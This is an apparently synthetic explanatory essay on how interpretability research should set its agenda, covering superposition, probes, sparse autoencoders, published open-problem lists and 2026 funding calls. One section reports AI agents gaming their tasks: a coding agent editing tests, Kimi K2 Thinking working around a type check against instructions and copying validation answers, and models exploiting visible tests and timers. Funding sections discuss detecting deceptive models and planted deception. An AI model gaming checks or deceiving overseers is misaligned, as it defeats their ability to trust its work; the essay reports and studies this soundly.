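# Which open questions interpretability research should prioritise, and how to choose an agenda for the field

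## What interpretability studies, and what a research agenda must settle

Interpretability is the study of how trained neural networks produce their behaviour. It exists as a separate field because nobody specifies that behaviour in advance. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) points out that developers design only the training process and, in almost all cases, do not understand the mechanisms it produces. A company can therefore sell a model that writes working software even if nobody on its staff can explain how the model does it.

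Researchers have explained small pieces of some networks in detail. They disagree about which pieces matter, how to choose the next one to study, and what result would show that they had explained anything. These disputes depend on a few technical terms.

### Weights, activations, features and circuits

A network's weights are the numbers that training adjusts and that normally stay fixed afterwards. Its activations are the numbers it computes from those weights while processing a particular input, so a French sentence and an English one produce different activations. The activations at any one place in the network form a list, often thousands of entries long, which can be treated mathematically as a point in a space with one dimension per entry.

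A feature is a property of the input, or of the model's own state, that the network represents, such as the text being in French. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) proposed that features correspond to directions in the space of activations. It gave examples from InceptionV1, an image classifier in which certain units respond to curved edges at particular angles. The proposal has held up as a working assumption, though *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) notes that some features have a more complicated geometry than a single direction.

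A single neuron, meaning one entry in the list, often doesn't stand for a single feature. Olah and colleagues describe an InceptionV1 neuron that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. They attributed this to superposition, in which the network represents more features than it has dimensions, so the feature directions have to overlap. They also found a neuron that detected cars and little else, and saw that the network spread the car feature across several neurons in the next layer that mainly detected dogs.

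Packing of this kind works because most features are absent from most inputs. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple example with three feature directions in a plane, 120 degrees apart. If only one feature is active, with strength *t*, the reading along its own direction is *t* and the readings along the other two are −*t*/2. Discarding the negative readings recovers the features exactly, even though three are stored in two dimensions. If all three are equally active, they cancel to zero, and no decoder can distinguish that input from an empty one. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) showed that small trained networks adopt such arrangements, but left it unclear how much carries over to large ones. Sparse autoencoders are an attempt to undo the packing by rewriting activations as a sum of a few items from a large learned dictionary.

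A circuit is a subset of a network's parts and connections said to carry out one behaviour. In InceptionV1, Olah and colleagues traced one pathway for dog heads facing left and a mirrored one for heads facing right. The two pathways inhibit each other over several layers and then feed neurons that respond to a dog head facing either way.

Three tools recur throughout the field:

- A probe is a small classifier trained to read a property from a model's activations. It detects a correlation, and the network itself may make no use of what the probe finds.
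- Ablation means removing or overwriting part of the activations to test what that part does.
- A steering vector is a direction that researchers add to the activations, or subtract from them, to change behaviour.

### A worked example

Take a network with only two numbers in its activation, and suppose that on some input they are (3, 1). Suppose also that a probe has suggested the direction (0.6, 0.8) for "this text is in French". That direction has length 1, so the strength of the feature is the projection of the activation onto it:

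3 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2.6

Ablating the feature means subtracting 2.6 times the direction, or (1.56, 2.08), which leaves (1.44, −1.08). The projection onto the direction is then 1.44 × 0.6 − 1.08 × 0.8 = 0. Steering towards French means adding a multiple of the direction instead. Adding it twice to the original activation gives (4.2, 2.6) and raises the projection from 2.6 to 4.6.

This arithmetic shows only that a linear reading along (0.6, 0.8) now returns zero. To find out whether the model stops replying in French, researchers have to run the rest of the network on the altered activation. The reply may not change, either because later layers never used that direction or because the network holds the same information somewhere else.

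A change in the reply would not settle the matter either. Suppose that a second feature, "this text is formal", lies along (1, 0). The ablation lowers its reading from 3 to 1.44. Because the two features are in superposition and their directions overlap, removing French also removed about half of formality, and either loss could have changed the reply.

A poor score from a linear probe is also weak evidence that a feature is absent. Shi and colleagues store two on-or-off features in a single dimension, one as +1 and the other as −1. A decoder that uses the sign recovers both unless they occur together, so its errors become negligible as the features become rare, but the best linear decoder never explains more than half the variance of either.

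To keep such claims apart, Shi and colleagues grade them on six levels. Applied to the French direction, they come out roughly as follows.

| Claim | What a researcher would have to show |
|---|---|
| Representation | Some decoder guesses "French" better from the activation than a predictor that ignores it |
| Accessibility | A decoder of a stated kind, such as a linear one, recovers the feature's value to a stated accuracy |
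| Identification | A method recovers the direction (0.6, 0.8) itself from samples of activations |
| Functional substitution | Replacing the activation with a reconstruction of it preserves the model's behaviour |
| Causal deployment | Ablating or steering the feature changes behaviour through the claimed pathway |
| Mechanistic faithfulness | The account predicts the results of interventions that it was not fitted to |

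The levels are only roughly ordered. For instance, a reconstruction can preserve a model's behaviour while computing it in a different way. But a successful probe belongs near the top of the table and a claim to have explained the network at the bottom.

### Where the aim of reverse-engineering came from

Researchers hoped to reach the bottom row for a whole network before today's language models existed. In 2019, when Chris Olah led an interpretability team at OpenAI, another researcher wrote an interpretation of his reasoning, *Chris Olah’s views on AGI safety*. Its central analogy was reverse compilation, which turns a finished program back into source code that people can read. Olah expected the code recovered from a network to be enormous, perhaps the size of the Linux kernel, but still faithful to the model. Most other interpretability work at the time tried to approximate what a network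 did in particular cases.

Of the possible uses, Olah ranked auditing highest. Developers would inspect a model before release and, if it had learned something dangerous, discard it and train again. According to the account, the argument for auditing holds as long as the model is not actively deceiving the tools. Other hoped-for uses were designing networks deliberately instead of by trial and error, giving a model feedback on how it reached an answer, and learning about the world by studying a model's knowledge without letting the model act. Olah expected networks to become easier to interpret as they improved, up to about human level, and then to move towards concepts that are crisp but alien to people.

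*Zoom In* turned the ambition into a research programme the following year. It made three claims and labelled them speculative: that features are the basic units of networks, that weights connect features into circuits which people can study rigorously, and that similar features and circuits form in different networks. The evidence was good for the curve detectors. The researchers worked out a curve-detection algorithm from the weights, then set all the weights of a replacement by hand, and the replacement behaved much like the original. They had only what they called anecdotal evidence for the claim about different networks. That claim matters because if every network has its own parts, a catalogue of one network's parts is of little help in studying the next, and researchers would have to concentrate on a few important models and hope that those stop changing.

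Two of the best-known teams have since moved away from the original aim of complete reverse-engineering. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) announced Google DeepMind's change of direction. In December 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) described Anthropic's shift towards work likely to affect safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Researchers disagree about whether complete reverse-engineering still deserves a large share of the field's effort.

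### The question, the rule and the evidence

Olah and colleagues complained in 2020 that interpretability had no consensus on what to study, which methods to use or how to evaluate results. Researchers from deep learning wanted benchmarks, and those from human-computer interaction wanted user studies. Olah and colleagues argued for the standards of natural science, which require claims about a network to be falsifiable. A research agenda is one group's attempt to work without that consensus, so the group has to decide what question it wants to answer, how it will choose problems, and what evidence would count as success.

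The circuits programme settled all three. Its question was what algorithm a given set of weights carries out. Its rule was to study pieces of a network small enough to examine rigorously. Its evidence was successful prediction, since anyone who understands a circuit should be able to say what will change when somebody edits the weights. The essay admits that statements about circuits are much narrower than statements about a model's behaviour, but it suggests that, with enough effort, researchers could break the broad statements down into narrow ones. The case for the rule depends entirely on whether they can, which was untested in 2020.

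Nanda and colleagues give different answers. They ask what would directly solve a problem in the way of a safe outcome from advanced AI, choose problems where interpretability researchers have a comparative advantage, and measure progress empirically.

Both groups can fairly say that they seek understanding. Sharkey and colleagues define understanding a network as the ability to use knowledge of its mechanisms either to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to accomplish other practical goals with it. The two groups disagree mostly about which of these abilities to pursue. Suppose a team studies a model's internals and uses what it learns to build a probe that reliably flags dangerous requests, but cannot say how the model computes the property that the probe reads. The team has met the practical part of the definition but has barely begun on the predictive part.

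### One behaviour, several questions

The same difficulty appears within a single incident. Suppose an engineer asks a coding agent to repair a program that fails its tests, and the agent edits the tests instead. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in the evaluation of language models, classes such behaviour as reward hacking, which means improving a measured score by exploiting flaws in the measure. The survey cites reports by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, of frontier models exploiting visible tests, cached answers and the evaluation timer. The engineer wants to know why the agent edited the tests, and that question could mean at least four things.

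It could mean "What in the situation set the behaviour off?" Researchers can answer that with black-box methods, which use only a model's inputs and outputs. They change one element of the situation, run the model many times and compare the rates. *If we had a misalignment warning shot, would we be able to tell?*, a 2026 article on investigating bad actions by models, describes a case similar to the test-editing one. The model Kimi K2 Thinking had to add an automatic type check to a code library and then commit a file, but errors already in the library blocked the commit. In 13% of runs, the model found a way around the check, against its instructions, instead of fixing the errors. When the investigators reduced the number of errors, the rate of workarounds fell smoothly, so the amount of work required was evidently part of the cause.

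The engineer might instead be asking whether the agent knew its action was unwanted. The article calls a bad action misalignment if the system knew it violated the user's intent and went ahead, and a mistake if the system caused harm without realising. The distinction matters in practice because a simple filter that blocks destructive commands until a user approves them should be enough for a confused model, but a model that meant to subvert its overseers would work around it.

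Proof is much harder here, because many motives fit the same behaviour. When the investigators described the situation to Kimi in the third person, it never advised leaving the errors alone, which counts against an honest misunderstanding. They also let Kimi choose how broadly a reviewer would examine its work. A model hiding a shortcut should choose the narrow review more often after cheating than after honest work, but Kimi did not. The investigators concluded that the laziness was real and that they had no substantial evidence of misalignment, though they acknowledged that Kimi might have recognised the test or found it confusing. *Model Incrimination*, a paper on the same line of work, uses agreement between independent experiments as its standard because nobody has the true answer to check against.

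One experiment is rarely enough to answer this question. In another case from the article, Kimi was supposed to improve a prompt for solving mathematics problems in general, but it often copied the answers to the validation problems into the prompt. It stopped once the investigators made it write down after every turn whether it was at risk of doing this. They took this as evidence that the copying was due to poor judgement and not reward hacking. But a model that knew all along what it was doing might also have stopped if it took the new requirement as a sign of closer supervision.

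Even the word "knew" may assume too much, because one circuit in a model might drive an action while another represents disapproval of it. The article accepts this point, which it credits to Lindsey, and therefore treats a motive as any simple factor that helps to explain behaviour across many contexts.

An interpretability researcher might take the question to be about mechanism, and ask which internal computation led from the failing test to the edit. None of the Kimi experiments above addresses this. Answering it requires white-box methods, which use the model's weights or activations, and evidence from the last two rows of the table. If ablating some direction stopped the tampering, the researcher would still have to rule out side effects like the lost formality in the worked example, and then predict the outcome of interventions not yet tried. The scope of the claim also matters, because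 an account of one run may fail on the next. Sharkey and colleagues distinguish why a model made one particular decision from how it solves a general class of problems.

Finally, researchers may ask why training led one model to tamper with tests when another does not. The evidence then comes from comparing models. *EvalSafetyGap* cites a benchmark on which DeepSeek-V3 exploited loopholes in 0.6% of cases, while R1-Zero, a variant its developers tuned further by reinforcement learning, did so in 13.9%. The survey describes this evidence as suggestive and limited to one model family. A developer could reasonably take it as a reason to examine the reinforcement learning stage, but it does not show what either model computed in any single run.

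## Published lists of open problems and the funding calls around them

Interpretability research has hundreds of open questions. Sharkey and colleagues tried to collect them in a review released in January 2025 and published in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* that September. Its 29 authors worked at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and more than a dozen other companies, universities and institutes. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, combined their contributions into one text for the philanthropy Schmidt Sciences, which paid for the work. The authors say the review doesn't necessarily reflect the views of any one of them.

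The review sorts problems into three groups: methods and their foundations, applications such as monitoring a model or predicting its behaviour, and social problems. The social problems include overclaiming, which the review treats as something for the field to deal with. In 2023, for example, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz told a committee of the UK House of Lords that recent advances had resolved the "black box" problem, a claim the review calls false.

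Most of the problems about methods concern one of three steps: decomposing a network into parts, describing what each part does, and validating the description by testing its predictions. If the predictions fail, researchers change the description or the decomposition. In probing, researchers work in the other direction, starting with a concept and looking for something in the network that matches it.

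### Five of the problems

Decomposition is the least settled step. Neurons and layers make poor units, so many researchers turned to sparse autoencoders, whose reconstructions lose information. When one team replaced activations in GPT-4 with reconstructions from a sparse autoencoder with a dictionary of 16 million items, the model predicted text only as well as one trained with a tenth of the computing power. A larger dictionary reduces the error, but one large enough to give every data point its own entry would explain nothing. Sharkey and colleagues also object that a dictionary describes activations, whereas a network's mechanisms lie in its weights, so even a perfect dictionary would list the quantities a network computes without showing how it computes them.

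Researchers usually describe a part of a network by collecting the inputs that activate it most strongly and looking for what they have in common. In 2021 Bolukbasi and colleagues tried this on the language model BERT, and annotators gave the same direction in the activation space very different meanings depending on which dataset the inputs came from. People can also find plausible explanations for arbitrarily chosen directions, so a sensible label is weak evidence that a direction is a real unit of the network's computation.

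Probes have a related weakness, which is that they can rely on information the model doesn't use. Suppose an activation has two entries. The first is +1 if a statement sounds confident and −1 if it sounds hesitant. The second is +1 if the statement is true and −1 if it is false, and the later layers use only this second entry. If all the true statements in the training data sound confident and all the false ones sound hesitant, the two entries always match, so a probe that reads only the first will label every training statement correctly. Flipping the first entry by hand would then change the probe's label but not the model's answer. On new data where confidence is unrelated to truth, the probe would be right half the time.

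Real activations have thousands of entries, so a probe can find many more accidental matches. A more powerful probe doesn't help, because in the limit it measures only how much information about the concept the activations contain, whether or not the network uses any of it. Sharkey and colleagues therefore treat a successful probe as a source of hypotheses. Researchers can test a hypothesis by intervening on the activations, or by changing the concept in the input (for example, replacing a dog in a picture with a cat), and observing the effect. Correlation alone may be enough for a monitor, provided it holds on the inputs the monitor will receive.

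To find a circuit, researchers pick a task, find the parts of the network that matter for it, and check whether those parts alone reproduce the network's performance. Miller and colleagues showed in 2024 that a circuit can match the network's average performance on a task but match it badly on individual examples. For example, if the network scores 5 on each of two inputs and the circuit scores 9 and 1, both average 5. The review adds that researchers have mostly chosen tasks that are simple to define and study, and that attempts to find circuits for arbitrary behaviours have been less successful.

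The last of the five is anomaly detection, in which a monitor raises an alarm when a model acts for an abnormal internal reason, even if the action looks ordinary. The monitor would have to tell one mechanism from another, though nobody would need to know what each mechanism does. Current dictionaries identify active features rather than active mechanisms.

### The list as a guide to choice

Sharkey and colleagues do not rank these problems. They do name four axes along which methods can improve. One is the contrast between dividing a network well and describing its parts deeply. The others are how much of the network a method covers, how wide a range of tasks it covers, and whether it follows mechanisms during training or only afterwards. Different goals need progress on different axes:

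| Goal | Progress that it depends on |
|---|---|
| Check a model for signs of unsafe reasoning | Shallow descriptions may be enough, for the parts active in worrying situations |
| Flag actions taken for abnormal reasons | Much better decomposition, with little description |
| Edit one piece of a model's knowledge | Better decomposition and strong descriptions |
| Predict which abilities training will produce | An account of how mechanisms change during training |
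| Prove that a property holds on every input in a given range | Understanding over the whole range, well beyond current methods for large models |

This is useful to a team that already has a goal. For instance, a team that wants to build a monitor next year can leave the study of training dynamics to others. The review offers less help with choosing a goal. It suggests that auditing, debugging and monitoring suit interpretability researchers, because most of machine learning already works on changing what models do and hardly anyone else studies the mechanisms. It also recommends pursuing scientific and engineering goals together, but this rules out very few options.

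Few of the listed problems specify a result that would settle them. Formal verification is the clearest exception, since a proof either exists or doesn't. Researchers have proved bounds on the accuracy of a one-layer network trained on an artificial task, but with great difficulty. The call for interpretability tools to beat other methods on realistic tasks is nearly as definite, because a comparison can show whether they do. The review also lists stronger theoretical foundations and efficient, accurate ways to attribute an output to its causes, but it sets no threshold for either. Another open problem is which network everyone should study as a standard, as biologists do with the fruit fly, and only agreement among researchers could settle it.

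In December 2022, Nanda's sequence of posts, *200 Concrete Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, had proposed much smaller projects that people could expect to finish. Its subjects included toy language models, networks trained to carry out simple algorithms, circuits in ordinary language models, and superposition. A reader soon turned the sequence into a table, the *Spreadsheet for 200 Concrete Problems in Interpretability*, so that people could sort the problems by difficulty, find collaborators and avoid repeating finished work.

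The list became outdated quickly, however. About a year and a half later, Apollo Research published project ideas it had gathered while deciding what to work on next. It credited lists like Nanda's with helping people enter the field, but said that many of the 200 problems no longer reflected what some researchers saw as the frontier. The broad problems in the 2025 review should stay relevant for longer, but they give a newcomer much less idea of where to start.

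### What the funding calls ask for

Funders have limited money, so they have to rank open problems. In 2026 Schmidt Sciences, which had paid for the broad review, opened a pilot programme on one topic from it. The programme funds research on whether interpretability methods can detect deceptive behaviour in language models and steer the models' reasoning to eliminate it. Grants run from $300,000 to $1 million over one to three years, and the deadline is 26 May 2026. Schmidt Sciences may invest much more if the results are good.

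Reviewers judge proposals on fit with the agenda, rigour, potential impact, feasibility, the team's expertise and cost. The most demanding requirement is that the resulting tools should outperform baselines without access to the model's weights. Schmidt Sciences also welcomes negative results showing that ordinary fine-tuning (further training on chosen examples) consistently beats steering methods inspired by interpretability.

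The call excludes work on sparse autoencoder training objectives unless it measures the effect on monitoring or steering. It also excludes forecasting how models generalise, extracting scientific knowledge from them and general-purpose auditing, unless a project explicitly tests the effect on deceptive behaviour. The 2025 review includes all of these topics, so a researcher who used it to choose a problem could easily have chosen one that the review's own sponsor would not fund through this programme a year later.

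Schmidt Sciences counts behaviour as deceptive when a model's words or actions conflict with what its internal state represents as true, or as the best thing to do. Scoring a detector therefore requires independent evidence of what the model represents, and a probe meant to detect truth may be detecting confidence instead, as in the two-entry example. A competition described in Schmidt Sciences' *AI Interpretability* programme could partly avoid this problem. It sets red teams against blue teams, and the blue teams must reveal deceptive behaviours that they don't know about in advance. If the red team built the deception in, the organisers have a known answer to check against. Success on planted deception may not carry over to deception that arises in ordinary training.

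The US government's call started from the needs of military and intelligence users. DARPA's *AI Forge* (2026) is a joint programme of the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency and the National Science Foundation. Its list of challenges, published in June, drew on a workshop in January 2026 with eight AI companies and the chief AI officers of more than fifteen defence and intelligence agencies. It poses five questions under the heading of interpretability:

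- How can causal methods move from academic demonstrations to tools with which operators predict and audit a model's behaviour?
- If a system fails only after a long series of interactions, how can investigators find the cause without access to its internals?
- How can automated systems produce explanations that people can verify?
- How can operators trace an agent's goals, planning, use of tools and memory?
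- How can people evaluate AI systems for scientific discovery once those systems surpass human experts?

The second question excludes model internals, so it would fail the Schmidt Sciences test, which requires a winning method to get its advantage from them. The fifth is about checking scientific results and has little to do with how a network produces its behaviour. A total for "interpretability funding" would therefore combine rather different kinds of work.

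Demand for this money is considerable. DARPA received nearly 130 responses when it asked universities about their expertise. Griffin (2026) puts awards at $750,000 to $3 million per project. DARPA promised to revise the challenges every six months, and the second version is much shorter. On the programme's portal, GovSignals lists only two interpretability challenges for that cycle: predicting emerging failures and identifying their causes. The question about scientific discovery has moved to a new heading, AI assurance. Few academic projects finish within six months, so a team that designs its work around one version of the list may well report its results under another.

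Companies and competition organisers have tended to pick domains where they can check the answers. The company Martian, which offered a $1 million prize, complained that interpretability is too often correlational, of little use to engineers, limited to narrow successes and unable to scale to the largest models. It focused the prize on models that write code, because people can test and trace code. The interpretability challenge that AIMO opened in July 2026 is narrower. Entrants submit a method that classifies whether a given model answers a given mathematics problem robustly, and the organisers run it without internet access. It is easy to check who won such a contest, but the winning classifier might still rest on a correlation, which was Martian's first complaint.

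Interpretability also competes for money within wider programmes. Open Philanthropy's *TAIS RFP* included activation monitoring, feature representations, toy models and interpretability benchmarks among its technical AI safety topics. The UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) reports £27 million for its Alignment Project, which covers alignment research in general.

### The August 2025 meeting and the size of the field

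Some researchers would have divided the effort differently. In August 2025 Anthropic and Goodfire, an interpretability company, organised a meeting called "Interpretability: the next 5 years" and invited participants to contribute short discussion papers. Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, responded to six common objections to the field and found the one about safety hardest to answer. His example was GPT-4o, which at one point became extremely sycophantic. Its developers noticed the problem in the model's behaviour and fixed it by changing the later stages of training and the system prompt, the standing instructions given to the model. As far as was publicly known, no analysis of circuits or activations had warned of the problem or helped to fix it.

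Potts recommended deeper theory, analysis of phenomena people care about, more concrete improvements to models, and diversifying away from AI safety. He wrote the paper before the meeting, so it records one participant's opinion. The following year, Schmidt Sciences and DARPA acted against his last recommendation by tying their funding closely to safety and security. But Schmidt's requirement that tools beat methods without access to model weights addresses the gap Potts saw in the GPT-4o case, because a tool that met it would have contributed something that behavioural testing could not.

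Calls of this size can shift the field because so few people work in it. Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Pragmatic interpretability* (2025) estimates that the equivalent of 30 to 60 full-time researchers worked on the pragmatic approach. If one researcher costs $200,000 a year, a $1 million grant pays for five researcher-years, and a dozen such grants would fund 60 researchers for a year. The estimate is only a rough guide to the approach's share of the field, because the category is loosely defined. The names listed under it include Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, and the philosopher David Chalmers, and another reviewer might have put one of its listed outputs, a study of audits for hidden objectives, in a different category.

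### Which problems moved in 2026

Monitoring has made practical progress. Schmidt Sciences describes supervised probing as the best current method for detecting deceptive behaviour, but adds that no universal detector exists and that nobody can reliably steer a model to be completely truthful. The complaint that features lack a definition has also become easier to address. In 2026, Shi and colleagues set out six levels of claim that researchers can use to state exactly what they have shown about a feature, although the levels do not identify which features a given network uses.

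Two other problems now have more definite targets. Entrants in the White-Box Estimation Challenge try to predict a network's average behaviour from its weights, which makes part of the prediction problem a scored contest. Other researchers now train models to put activations into words, which could automate the describing step. DARPA warns that automation may produce fluent explanations that do not match what the model computes.

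Theory has progressed least. IPAM, a mathematics institute in Los Angeles, held a workshop called *Foundations of Interpretability* from 31 August 2026. One of its starting points was that even an untrained network can yield visually compelling explanations. In *Interpretability*, a talk on the opening day, Batson (2026) said that his team at Anthropic had found many phenomena in trained models that resemble those of biology or psychology, and had mapped some of them to specific directions and matrices. But he said the field still lacked a strong theory of what in the data, the model and the training process gives rise to them. He offered mathematicians a set of concrete open problems, some of which they could study in toy models.

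## Sparse autoencoders: how a large research investment was reassessed

Researchers invested heavily in sparse autoencoders (SAEs) as a way to decompose neural networks, and Google DeepMind's interpretability team spent much of 2024 on them. When the team tested SAEs on a practical task, a simpler method did better, and in 2025 the team scaled back its SAE research. Other researchers have since replied that such tests were a poor fit for SAEs.

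### How an SAE works

An SAE is a small network that researchers train on the activations of a larger one. Its encoder turns an activation *x* into a code *z*, which has one entry for each item in the dictionary and is almost all zeros. Its decoder turns the code back into a reconstruction *x̂*:

*z* = σ(*Ex* + *b*)

*x̂* = *Dz* + *c*

*E* and *D* are tables of weights, *b* and *c* are lists of constants, and σ sets values below a threshold to zero. Each column of *D* is the direction of one dictionary item, so the reconstruction is a sum of a few directions, each multiplied by its entry in the code. Training adjusts all these numbers to reduce a loss with two parts:

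loss = ‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λ × (number of non-zero entries in *z*)

The squared term is the reconstruction error, and the other term is a sparsity penalty that adds λ for each item used. Some versions instead penalise the sum of the entries or keep only the largest few.

Take the earlier example of a network with two numbers in its activation, (3, 1), where "French" lies along (0.6, 0.8) and "formal" along (1, 0). Projecting the activation onto the French direction gave 2.6, but part of that came from formality, because the directions overlap. An SAE with both directions in its dictionary can separate them:

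1.25 × (0.6, 0.8) + 2.25 × (1, 0) = (3, 1)

In the code, French has a strength of 1.25. The SAE learns its directions, including the one for French, from unlabelled activations, and researchers label them afterwards, usually with the help of a language model.

This made SAEs look like a general solution. According to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the team hoped SAEs would give an interpretable representation of any activation, which would have made many other problems easier. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, from the same team, describe a larger hope that the items would be the true concepts inside the model. Early results were encouraging. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) recount in *Position* that SAEs trained on a one-layer language model found features for Arabic text and for citations in scientific papers. Anthropic later found a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge and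 used it to make a chatbot that mentioned the bridge in every response.

### What a lower error means

Researchers had no list of a model's true features to check an SAE's learned features against, so they compared SAEs by their reconstruction error at a given sparsity. New designs kept lowering this error, but *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* reports that the team did not know how low it had to be, or how to tell from a given error what an SAE could do.

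In the two-number example, using both items incurs a penalty of 2λ and leaves no error. Using only "formal" gives the reconstruction (3, 0), with a penalty of λ and a squared error of 1. If λ is 1.5, the totals are 3 and 2.5, so training favours leaving French out. The reconstruction still keeps 90% of the activation's squared length, but it contains no information about the text's language.

A dictionary with no item for French would leave the same error, and adding one would move French from the error into the code. Larger SAEs do capture concepts that smaller ones left in the error. That is progress, but it also means any remaining error may contain more concepts, and we can't tell which ones from its size.

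In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) showed on artificial data that SAEs can reconstruct activations well while missing most of the true features. They built 100-dimensional activations from 3,200 known feature directions, with about 20 active at a time, and gave four SAE designs the correct dictionary size and sparsity. When some features were much more common than others, as in real models, all four designs explained about 71% of the variance in the activations. Three of them recovered only 7–9% of the true features, and the best, TopK, recovered 43%. Nearly all the recovered features were the common ones.

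The TopK autoencoder recovered 99.9% of features when all features were equally common, so a better design can help a great deal. Rare features are harder to recover, because leaving one out adds little to the average error. This is a problem for safety work, since a model may rarely represent a concept like deception when processing ordinary text.

### The test on harmful intent

Smith and colleagues argued that if SAEs were ever going to support ambitious goals, they should already make something new possible. They tested this on the task of detecting harmful intent in users' prompts. They expected a probe limited to a few SAE features to learn fewer spurious correlations than an ordinary linear probe, and so to work better on prompts unlike its training data.

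The experiments used Gemma 2 9B, an open Google model, and SAEs from Gemma Scope, a public collection that Google DeepMind released in 2024. The probes' 4,046 training prompts included harmful requests wrapped in jailbreaks, which are texts meant to get around a model's refusals. They also included prompts that only looked harmful, such as a request to count the words in a dangerous question. The 3,850 test prompts came from other datasets and used jailbreaks and disguises that did not appear in the training prompts.

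The linear probe had an AUROC above 0.999 on this unfamiliar set. AUROC is the chance that a classifier ranks a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A probe that used a single SAE feature could not fit the training data. A probe that used about 20 features fitted the training data and did well on new prompts of the same kind, but it did distinctly worse than the linear probe on the unfamiliar set. Training the SAEs further on conversations closed only about half the gap.

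Marks, who had used SAEs in earlier research, objected that even a perfect SAE might have lost, because the experiment tested whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on only a few concepts. Marks thought a fairer test would let people read the features and exclude those that looked irrelevant. A member of the team replied that detecting harmful intent matters in practice, and that such a large gap counts against SAEs whatever caused it.

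Another of the team's results avoids most of this objection. They trained a linear probe on the SAE's whole reconstruction, with no limit on the number of features. It scored less than 0.002 lower than a probe on the original activations on familiar prompts, but 0.048 lower on unfamiliar ones. The reconstruction had evidently lost something the probe needed, and a test on familiar data would barely have shown the loss.

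One point in favour of SAEs is that the team had used them to clean the data. An SAE feature for question marks separated harmful from harmless prompts very well, because only the harmless set contained questions. If the team had not noticed this, the linear probe might have learned the same shortcut and done worse.

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni and Engels, 2025), a larger study, reached a similar conclusion. The researchers built probes for 113 classification tasks, such as deciding whether a name belongs to a basketball player, and made the tasks harder with scarce data, unbalanced classes and wrong labels. SAE probes did best on some datasets, but adding them to a set of ordinary methods brought no consistent improvement. Simple methods also found faults in datasets about as well as SAEs did. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, the researchers describe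 being misled several times by promising results that disappeared once they looked hard for a strong alternative to SAEs.

### AxBench: detection and steering

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared SAEs with other methods on 500 concepts in each of four settings (two layers in each of two Gemma 2 models). The concepts came from the published labels of Gemma Scope features, so each one supposedly had a matching SAE feature. Supervised methods got 144 labelled examples per concept. For steering, a language model gave each reply three ratings from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the instruction and reading fluently. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, so it is zero if any rating is zero.

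| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting a model | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning | not tested | 0.615 |
| Difference between average activations with and without the concept | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| SAE feature with the matching label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature chosen using the labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
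| Classifier that counts words | 0.914 | not tested |

The two SAE rows use the same dictionary, but choosing the feature from examples instead of by its label raised the detection score from 0.695 to 0.917. This suggests that bad labels caused most of the failure at detection. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that automatic labelling tends to produce shallow descriptions tied to particular words. But 0.917 is hardly better than the score from counting words, and choosing features from examples did not improve steering.

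In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) offered a partial rebuttal. They labelled features by matching their activity to the tags, such as "baseball", that Stack Exchange users put on posts, and kept the 50 best matches from each forum. Features chosen this way steered about as well as LoRA on several forums, though still worse than prompting. Better labels therefore help with steering too. But the procedure selects concepts that the SAE already represents well, which may not include the one someone needs to steer towards. Jørgensen and Hansen call feature steering controlled damage to the model, and expect it to be more useful in research than in products.

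SAEs also disappointed at unlearning, which means removing knowledge from a model. Farrell and colleagues tried to use them to remove knowledge related to biosecurity, and both Smith and colleagues and Peng and colleagues count the result as negative.

SAEs have done better on a few tasks of this kind. Smith and colleagues report that Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic found SAEs had a slight advantage in detecting biology-related misuse when the classifier used each feature's highest value anywhere in the prompt. Peng and colleagues cite a classifier for personal information, built by Nguyen and colleagues, as evidence that SAEs can compete when cost and efficiency are taken into account.

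### Features for what a model knows

The successes of sparse autoencoders have come mostly from exploration. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) investigated why language models sometimes invent facts about unfamiliar things. They asked Gemma 2 models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got every fact wrong.

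For each SAE feature, the researchers subtracted the share of unknown entities that activated it from the share of known entities that did. A feature active on 90% of known entities and 5% of unknown ones would score 0.85. They calculated this score separately for four types of entity and ranked each feature by its lowest score, so that a feature that responded only to famous athletes would not rank highly. To find features for unknown entities, they reversed the subtraction. The top-ranked features responded to more than one type of entity. One responds to LeBron James and to "Yellow Submarine", and another to an invented player called Wilson Brown and to "Turquoise Submarine".

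To test whether the model uses these directions, the researchers asked the chat version of the smaller model 100 questions about unknown entities. Adding the "unknown" direction made it refuse almost every time. Altering the weights so that the model could no longer write to that direction greatly reduced refusals, and adding the "known" direction could make the model invent an answer when it would otherwise have refused. The effects were weaker in the two larger models. The added vector also had to be about twice as long as the activation, although the researchers compared the results with those from adding equally long vectors along random SAE features.

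The SAEs had learned these directions from the model before its chat training, so chat training apparently reused an existing mechanism. But the search relied on a labelled set of known and unknown entities, and subtracting one group's average activations from the other's might have given a similar direction. The study is therefore stronger evidence that the feature exists than it is that only an SAE could have found it.

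Researchers made other discoveries with less to start from. Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic used a method closely related to SAEs to study a model writing a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". As Peng and colleagues describe it, a feature for "rabbit" was active before the model began the second line, which it ended with that word. Interventions confirmed that the model had planned the rhyme. Researchers have also used SAEs to extract a hidden goal from a model trained to have one.

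### The decision and the reply to it

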